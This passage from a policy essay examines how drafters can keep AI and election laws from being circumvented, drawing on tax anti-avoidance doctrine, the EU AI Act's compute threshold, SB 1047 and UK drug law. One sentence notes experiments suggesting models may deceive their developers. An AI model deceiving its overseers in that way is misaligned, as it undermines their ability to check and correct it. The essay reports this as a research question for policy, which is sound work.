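where n is the number of decisions the law will govern, D is the cost of drafting and a is the cost of advice and judgement for each decision. The small letters r and s stand for rule and standard.

Suppose a compute threshold costs $2 million to research and a standard costs $200,000 to write, and each decision then costs a developer $10,000 under the threshold and $100,000 under the standard (all these costs are invented). The threshold saves $90,000 per decision, so it recovers its extra $1.8 million after 20 decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten US firms develop the most advanced AI. If each makes one such decision a year, the threshold takes two to four years to break even. A threshold that needs replacing every two years would at best break even. A fixed threshold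 makes more sense for campaign advertising, where thousands of campaigns buying advertisements would pass 20 decisions almost at once.

Kaplow also argues that if people can learn a rule's content more easily, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than it would a standard that gets its content only after they act. This is an advantage when people want to comply, but those who want to avoid the rule also learn exactly where it stops.

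Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed laws. The 2023 chip controls were a detailed rule, with several bands of performance and density, while "reasonable safeguards" is a simple standard. So if a rule fits its purpose badly, drafters can add detail instead of turning it into a standard.

A standard that does not state its criteria has the drawbacks of relying on judgement and gives developers little guidance. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, described the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers cannot design a model to fall just outside criteria they have not seen, but they also cannot plan to comply with them.

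### Anti-avoidance doctrines in tax

Tax authorities have long supplemented exact rules with broad standards. In the US, the business-purpose doctrine requires a transaction to have some purpose besides saving tax, and the economic-substance doctrine requires it to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position. A court can deny the tax saving if a transaction fails these tests, even if it fits the wording of the tax code.

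*An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines* (Weisbach 2002) examines how such doctrines affect the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how strongly reported income responds to tax. Suppose a tax increase leads people to report 10% less income, partly through transactions that exist only on paper. If a stronger doctrine blocks some of these transactions, the drop might be only 6%. In Weisbach's analysis, the smaller drop makes the tax system more efficient. In the switching model, the doctrine raises S, the cost of moving to an uncovered form.

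The doctrines cannot identify avoidance perfectly, and taxpayers change their behavior in response to them. For example, a company might attach a small real business to a tax scheme to give the scheme a second purpose. An AI company could similarly add a human reviewer whose work makes no difference.

O'Reilly, in *Economics and Economic Substance*, entirely rejects the economic case for denying the tax benefit. He argues that a transaction that is profitable only after tax does not necessarily waste resources, and that economic analysis does not suggest that denying the benefit makes taxation less wasteful. A solar farm that loses money without its tax credit is an example, since the government created the credit to get people to build solar farms.

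O'Reilly's objection matters for AI rules because some changes companies make to escape a rule are good. For example, a developer might remove a dangerous feature solely to avoid a safety duty. A test based only on motive would count this as avoidance, so drafters should also ask whether the harm continued.

### Defining the function or the harm

Drafters can define what a rule covers by what it does instead of the form it takes. A labelling law could replace "AI-made video" with "a realistic depiction of a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do". A campaign could not then avoid the labelling requirement by switching from video to a cloned voice.

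The Grok investigations are modest evidence that this approach works. Privacy regulators could act where Ofcom generally could not, because Ofcom's powers depended on the type of service.

Lawmakers have considered the same approach for advanced models. In his veto message on SB 1047, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, the California governor asked whether to regulate based on cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

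Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law's scope can depend directly on a model's dangerous properties, at least for now. Some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers, but researchers disagree about whether these results predict how models behave in ordinary use. Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. If a law applied only after a developer had found a dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for one. A duty to test should therefore apply before anyone knows whether a model has such a property.

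Functional definitions can also cover far too much, as the Texas bill's definition of "decision" did. Yew and colleagues mention a proposal to turn the EU's AI Act into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act", which would cover companies that replace machine learning with traditional software. They warn that the proposal may lack public support.

### A bright line with a standard behind it

Article 51 of the AI Act combines a standard with a bright-line rule. The standard classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the rule presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Most developers can determine their status by calculating their training compute, and the European Commission can still designate models below the threshold in unusual cases.

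A May 2024 version of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match what such a model could do in 2024. Performance would have been judged on common benchmarks, so a smaller model trained with better methods could have qualified. But developers would have had to predict a model's test scores before training it. Legislators later replaced this wording with a cost threshold.

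Direct evidence on how well such combinations work is scarce. In the simulation of 80 firms, random audits and a check on harmful outcomes reduced harm while the legal limit stayed in place, which offers some support for checking more than whether firms meet the limit.

The main weakness of Article 51 is that the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold only if it knows about the model and has evidence of what the model can do. Developers whose models most warrant designation may have the least reason to volunteer that information.

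The bright line also needs ongoing clarification. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice. They also ask what should happen if a covered model helps discover a more efficient design that the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. If two states answer such questions differently, one may cover a model that the other leaves out, even if both set the same threshold.

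### Power to extend a rule later

Legislators can let a minister or agency extend a rule without a new statute, as the UK did for chatbots in 2026. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the AI Act's test for systemic risk and add benchmarks and other indicators to the test. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's thresholds from January 2027.

Such a power is useful only if it covers the form that activity moves into. For example, doubt about whether US export powers extended to rented chips helped keep rentals outside the rules. Drafters should therefore check whether the power, as well as the rule, would cover each likely substitute.

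In the United States, courts may read these powers narrowly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points to two changes in doctrine. The Supreme Court ended "Chevron deference" in 2024, so judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. A vague power to cover "similar technologies" would therefore be a weak basis for regulating a whole new industry.

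Giving a minister the power to extend a law also raises a democratic objection, because the minister could apply it to activities that legislators never debated. Legislators can limit this risk by naming the harm that justifies an extension and requiring a vote before it takes effect, though each added step makes the power slower to use.

### Anti-circumvention clauses

An anti-circumvention clause extends a rule to conduct that someone has arranged to avoid it. A general version might read: "This Act applies to an arrangement if one of its main purposes is to avoid a duty under this Act and it creates substantially the same risk." The second condition answers O'Reilly's objection, because the clause would not apply to a developer that removed the risk.

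Drafters can also write a specific clause for a route they have already identified. SB 1047 had one for "covered model derivatives". According to Pistillo and Villalobos, these included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software and some copies with limited fine-tuning. A company therefore could not have escaped the bill by renaming a model or building it into an app. But the definition depended on the word "copy", and a new model trained on a covered model's answers is arguably not a copy, so the bill might not have covered distillation.

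A law's counting rules can also limit substitution. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could game a compute threshold if the counting method varied with context or covered only a single training run. Fixing the method in advance prevents this without requiring proof of motive.

Evidence on general clauses comes mainly from tax. Many countries have adopted a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax authority deny the benefits of almost any transaction. But in *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2019) describe the rule's effect on companies as largely unstudied before their initial investigation. The effect is hard to measure partly because courts may already apply similar doctrines when a country adopts the rule.

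The main objection to a general clause is that it creates uncertainty. Honest companies may abandon useful products because they cannot tell whether a court would accept their reasons. In a law on political speech, the clause could also recreate the vagueness that got California's AB 2839 struck down. It is easier to apply to large companies with lawyers and written plans than to anonymous individuals, whose motives are hard to prove. It also would not cover an original gap, because people who were always outside the rule did nothing to escape it.

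### Duties on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced AI, instead of individual models or uses. Their sample text sets a threshold of $1 billion in research spending, either in the previous year or planned for the current one. Drafters could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance and medicine. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because development is slow and a finished pill rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. But a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many financial rules apply to the whole firm. They argue that AI development is more like banking.

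Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. Duties on the company could cover all of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a threshold based on company spending to need fewer updates, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

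There is little evidence yet on how this works for AI. ARI counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. The California and New York laws are already partly entity-based because they include revenue conditions.

Before the 2007 financial crisis, banks set up separate investment companies. An AI developer could similarly stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several affiliates, each spending $900 million, unless the law adds their spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the regulated entity may sometimes have to be a group of closely related companies.

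A threshold based on spending would miss a small company that finds a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, which is an argument for keeping a power to designate exceptional cases. The approach also poorly suits harms like sexual deepfakes, which a tiny company or one person can produce. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the risks of the most advanced systems and do not suggest it should replace all other rules.

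### Drug law as a test of breadth

Lawmakers have spent decades trying to keep up with chemists who alter banned drugs. They have used three main approaches, each broader than the last.

| Law | Test | What a seller might try |
|---|---|---|
| UK Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 | Is the substance on the list of controlled drugs? | Sell a slightly different chemical |
| US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act 1986 | Is it substantially similar to certain listed drugs, and intended for people to consume? | Dispute the similarity, or mark the packet "not for human consumption" |
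| UK Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 | Can it produce a psychoactive effect, and does no exemption apply? | Sell it illegally |

A list of banned substances gives the clearest notice but is the easiest to avoid. The US analogue act covers many new substances without naming them, but chemists can disagree about what counts as "substantially similar" to a controlled drug, so a seller may not know until trial whether a substance is covered. The UK's 2016 act avoids that question by defining banned substances only by their effect. It applies regardless of a substance's potential for harm, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?*, so it needs exemptions for ordinary products such as medicines, tobacco and caffeine.

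The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act came into force on May 26, 2016. One of its aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which a new drug appeared whenever the government banned an old one. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the act. The ban applied across the whole UK at once, so no unaffected region could serve as a control.

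Open sales largely ended. Police identified 332 retailers that had closed or stopped selling the new drugs, and most UK websites removed them before the act took effect. Prices appear to have risen and availability to have fallen. Street dealers became the main source, particularly for synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that affect the brain much as cannabis does. However, survey data suggested that shops and the internet remained important sources for recreational users.

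Sales moved to street dealers, who were less policed but still covered by the act, so broader wording could not have prevented the move. Police had recorded 492 arrests by December 2016 and 989 seizures by March 2017, which confirms that a market survived but does not measure its size.

Use among adults fell considerably, mostly among people aged 16 to 24. The Home Office thought the act was probably a large part of the reason, since overall drug use had not fallen in the same way. The fall suggests a displacement ratio below 1 for the general population, because fewer people used the drugs after the shops stopped selling them. The Home Office could not tell whether some people had switched to older illegal drugs, though interviews and similar evidence suggested that some vulnerable users had.

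The results were worse for several groups. Use among children under 16 did not change significantly, and use in prisons continued or increased. Synthetic cannabinoids also became stronger, although this was happening in other countries too. If half the sales stopped and the other half moved to dealers, where each sale did twice as much harm, the total harm would not have changed. The evidence on deaths is mixed, as they fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

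*Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by the drug reform campaign group Transform, calls the act an "extensive failure", while the Home Office concluded that the act had achieved most of its main aims. They agree on much of the evidence but differ in how they weigh the end of open sales against continued use. Transform's claim that use among homeless people had not fallen is less well supported, since the Home Office found large falls among vulnerable users in some regions and no change in others.

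New substances also kept appearing, although the Home Office based this on a small number of samples. It suggested that chemists might still want to stay off the 1971 act's list because of the act's heavier penalties. They might also be designing drugs to avoid other countries' laws. The first explanation matters for AI rules with several tiers, because companies still have a reason to move from the main rule to a broad backup rule if the backup carries much lighter duties.

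Two laws can also interfere with each other. UK ministers can use a temporary order to control a new drug quickly under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. But the order removes the drug from the scope of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, so possessing it in prison is no longer an offense under that act. The Home Office found that such orders had become less appealing for drugs that prisoners misuse.

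The act's breadth caused less trouble than one might expect. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide and synthetic cannabinoids fell outside it, but the courts ruled against them. The Home Office knew of no harm to trades that the act exempted. Drafters could list most of the legitimate psychoactive products in advance because there are relatively few. Harmless parodies and edits of political speech are too numerous to list, and US courts require laws restricting such speech to be much more narrowly tailored.

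### A worked example: labels on political advertisements

Suppose a state's first draft reads: "A registered political committee must label a video made with a listed AI tool if it runs as a paid advertisement that urges a vote for or against a candidate within 60 days of an election." The rule applies only when all six conditions hold, so a campaign can avoid the label by changing any one of them.

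Drafters should begin by stating the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein advise policymakers to identify it as precisely as possible, along with the actor best placed to prevent it. Here the harm is that voters mistake an AI-made depiction of a candidate for a real recording. The campaign that orders the depiction knows it is artificial and can easily add a label, so the campaign is a sensible place to start.

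Drafters can next find the nearest uncovered form for each condition and estimate the cost of switching to it. As in the earlier example, the label costs the campaign the equivalent of $5,000. S is the cost of switching, and V is the value the campaign loses. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Nearest uncovered form | S | V | Total | Would the campaign switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named item: listed AI tool | A tool that is not on the list | $100 | $0 | $100 | Yes |
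| Declared purpose: urges a vote | An advertisement that attacks the candidate without mentioning voting | $200 | $800 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Medium: video | A cloned voice or a still image | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 | Yes |
| Channel: paid advertisement | A post on the campaign's own account | $1,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Actor: registered committee | A sympathetic group outside the law's definition of a committee | $2,500 | $3,500 | $6,000 | No |
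| Numeric threshold: 60 days | The same advertisement 61 days before the vote | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 | No |

The last row is based on the assumption that voters would forget much of the message within two months. Using the outside group is unattractive to the campaign because it would lose control of the message and might break campaign finance law by coordinating with the group.

A real drafter should ask campaign staff and advertising buyers for a range of estimates. Some answers hardly depend on the exact numbers. For example, switching to an unlisted tool would be cheap under almost any assumption. The estimate for unpaid posts needs more care, because if reaching a smaller audience cost the campaign $4,500 instead of $3,000, the total would be $5,500 and the campaign would keep the paid advertisement.

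The smallest extension that covers all four easy workarounds might read: "A registered political committee must label a realistic AI-made depiction of a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do, if the committee publishes it, or pays or directs anyone else to publish it, within 60 days of an election." This wording drops the list of tools and the requirement to urge a vote, and it adds sound, images and the committee's own posts.

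The first draft required a label on any video made with a listed tool, even if AI produced only a background of mountains. The revised text is narrower in this respect. It applies only when AI generates a candidate's words or actions, which is closer to the harm.

After this change, the cheapest way to avoid the label costs $6,000, so a campaign that values an unlabelled message at $5,000 would add the label. A campaign that values it at $8,000 would still use the outside group. Extending the law to every group and individual would remove that option, but it would also cover satire by ordinary citizens, as the California and Hawaii laws did before courts blocked them.

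The extension carries some legal risk because US courts have not settled whether a state can require even a short label on a committee's political advertisements. The drafter could put paid advertisements and unpaid posts in separate sections that can each operate alone. A court that struck down the section on unpaid posts might then leave the section on paid advertisements in force.

This procedure addresses activity that shifts to avoid a rule, but not activity that the rule never covered. The revised text would not cover a video like the 2024 parody of Kamala Harris, because it came from a commentator and not a committee. If most misleading videos come from such people, committees are the wrong actors to regulate.

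Drafters could instead regulate the tools used to make content. Curl and Rozenshtein describe California's AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of generative AI to make hidden watermarks and information about a file's origin available. Such a signal could stay with a video no matter who posted it. But rules for tools are less targeted, because they also affect the many people who use the tools for harmless purposes. Someone who wanted to deceive voters could also choose a tool without a watermark.

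Finally, the law should specify when it will be reviewed and what data the review will use. If legislators introduced the bill in early 2027, the autumn 2026 election season could provide the baseline, since campaigns could not yet have reacted to the text. Researchers could count paid depictions in the platforms' public archives of political advertisements. They would also need a sample of unpaid posts by candidates, outside groups and ordinary users, with the number of views for each. They could then compare the results with those from a similar state without the law.

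If the law took effect in January 2028, its first full test would be that November's election. A report by March 2029 would leave more than a year to amend the law before the 2030 campaign. Legislators could decide in advance what results would lead them to act. For example, they might consider covering outside groups if the displacement ratio, measured in views, exceeded 0.5. If unlabelled paid advertisements had barely fallen, they should look at enforcement before changing the scope.

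### Starting narrow and amending quickly

Legislators have good reason to enact the first draft's core idea and wait to see what happens. A narrow rule burdens fewer people and gives opponents less to attack in court. Waiting also provides real data on substitutes, which legislators may guess wrong about, and so helps them avoid regulating a form that nobody uses. And a narrow rule may pass when a complete one would fail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

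States can also try different scopes. CSIS describes them as "laboratories of democracy" for AI law. If one state covers unpaid posts and its neighbor does not, researchers can compare the results, provided both collect similar data.

Legislatures seldom amend laws quickly. Texas passed its election deepfake law in 2019 and still had not extended it to sound recordings in 2026. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can change its chip rules without a new statute, took about ten months to replace the 2022 limits after officials knew that Nvidia's A800 was undermining them. If 30 harmful items a month shift to a form the law does not cover, and lawmakers take 18 months to cover it, 540 items escape the law in the meantime.

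Delay can also make a gap harder to close. Companies that have built products around it will lobby to keep it, and their customers may come to rely on those products. The next amendment may then have to exempt them.

Drafters can start with a narrow rule and widen it if evidence of substitution appears, but whether they should depends largely on the harm. Starting narrow is reasonable for a rule on labeling political posts, because a few missing labels do limited damage and researchers can find the posts afterwards. Waiting for evidence makes much less sense when a single failure could kill many people or when nobody outside the company would see the activity.

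Legislators can also commit themselves to amending a rule early. They might set an expiry date, so that the rule lapses unless they review and renew it, or let an agency add specified substitutes once the data reach an agreed level. A credible promise to act may itself reduce displacement, as the game-theory model of governments and companies predicts. However, opponents could end a rule that has an expiry date by blocking its renewal.

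### Testing a draft before it becomes law

Drafters can look for gaps before a rule takes effect by asking people to find ways around it, much as companies hire experts to break into their computer systems. Yew and colleagues did this for the AI Act. Their three conditions for "avoision" make a useful checklist because they exclude plain lawbreaking and strategies that cost too much to be worth trying. To apply the conditions, drafters must also write down the law's purpose, since otherwise nobody can judge whether a strategy defeats it.

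Yew and colleagues recommend stating expressly that a token human step does not take a system outside the AI Act, to stop companies from adding one to escape the Act's definition of an AI system. People often rely too heavily on a system's advice, so the extra step may not reduce the risk. Yew and colleagues also suggest independent risk assessments to prevent companies from placing themselves in a category with lighter rules, although the EU expects to limit such assessments at first because assessors lack experience.

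A testing team should include people who would look for a way around the rule. For the labelling law, that means a campaign lawyer, someone who buys political advertising and someone who makes AI videos. A free-speech lawyer could check whether the text is too broad by listing harmless messages it covers.

Language models can add many more ideas at little cost, as they did in SocioHack, but they also approve gaps that do not work. Drafters could sensibly have several different models propose strategies and lawyers check them. Each proposal should identify the exact words that exclude the conduct and estimate the cost of switching, so that the lawyers can discard weak ones quickly.

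Once drafters confirm a gap, they should fix the mechanism behind it, not just its visible features, and run the search again. They should also retest the harmless examples after every change, because a patch can close a gap by covering far more than it needs to.

A drafting office could measure how well the process works by trying it on an older law and counting how many later amendments it predicts. The best choice would be a law whose gaps became public after the models' training ended. Otherwise, a model may reproduce the answers from its training data.

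If drafters publish a list of gaps along with the bill, outside experts can check their work, but companies can also use the list. Keeping it private until the text is final reduces that risk but does not remove it, because a company can give the bill to its own models the day it is published. If the bill would regulate an AI developer, drafters should also avoid relying only on that developer's model to find gaps.
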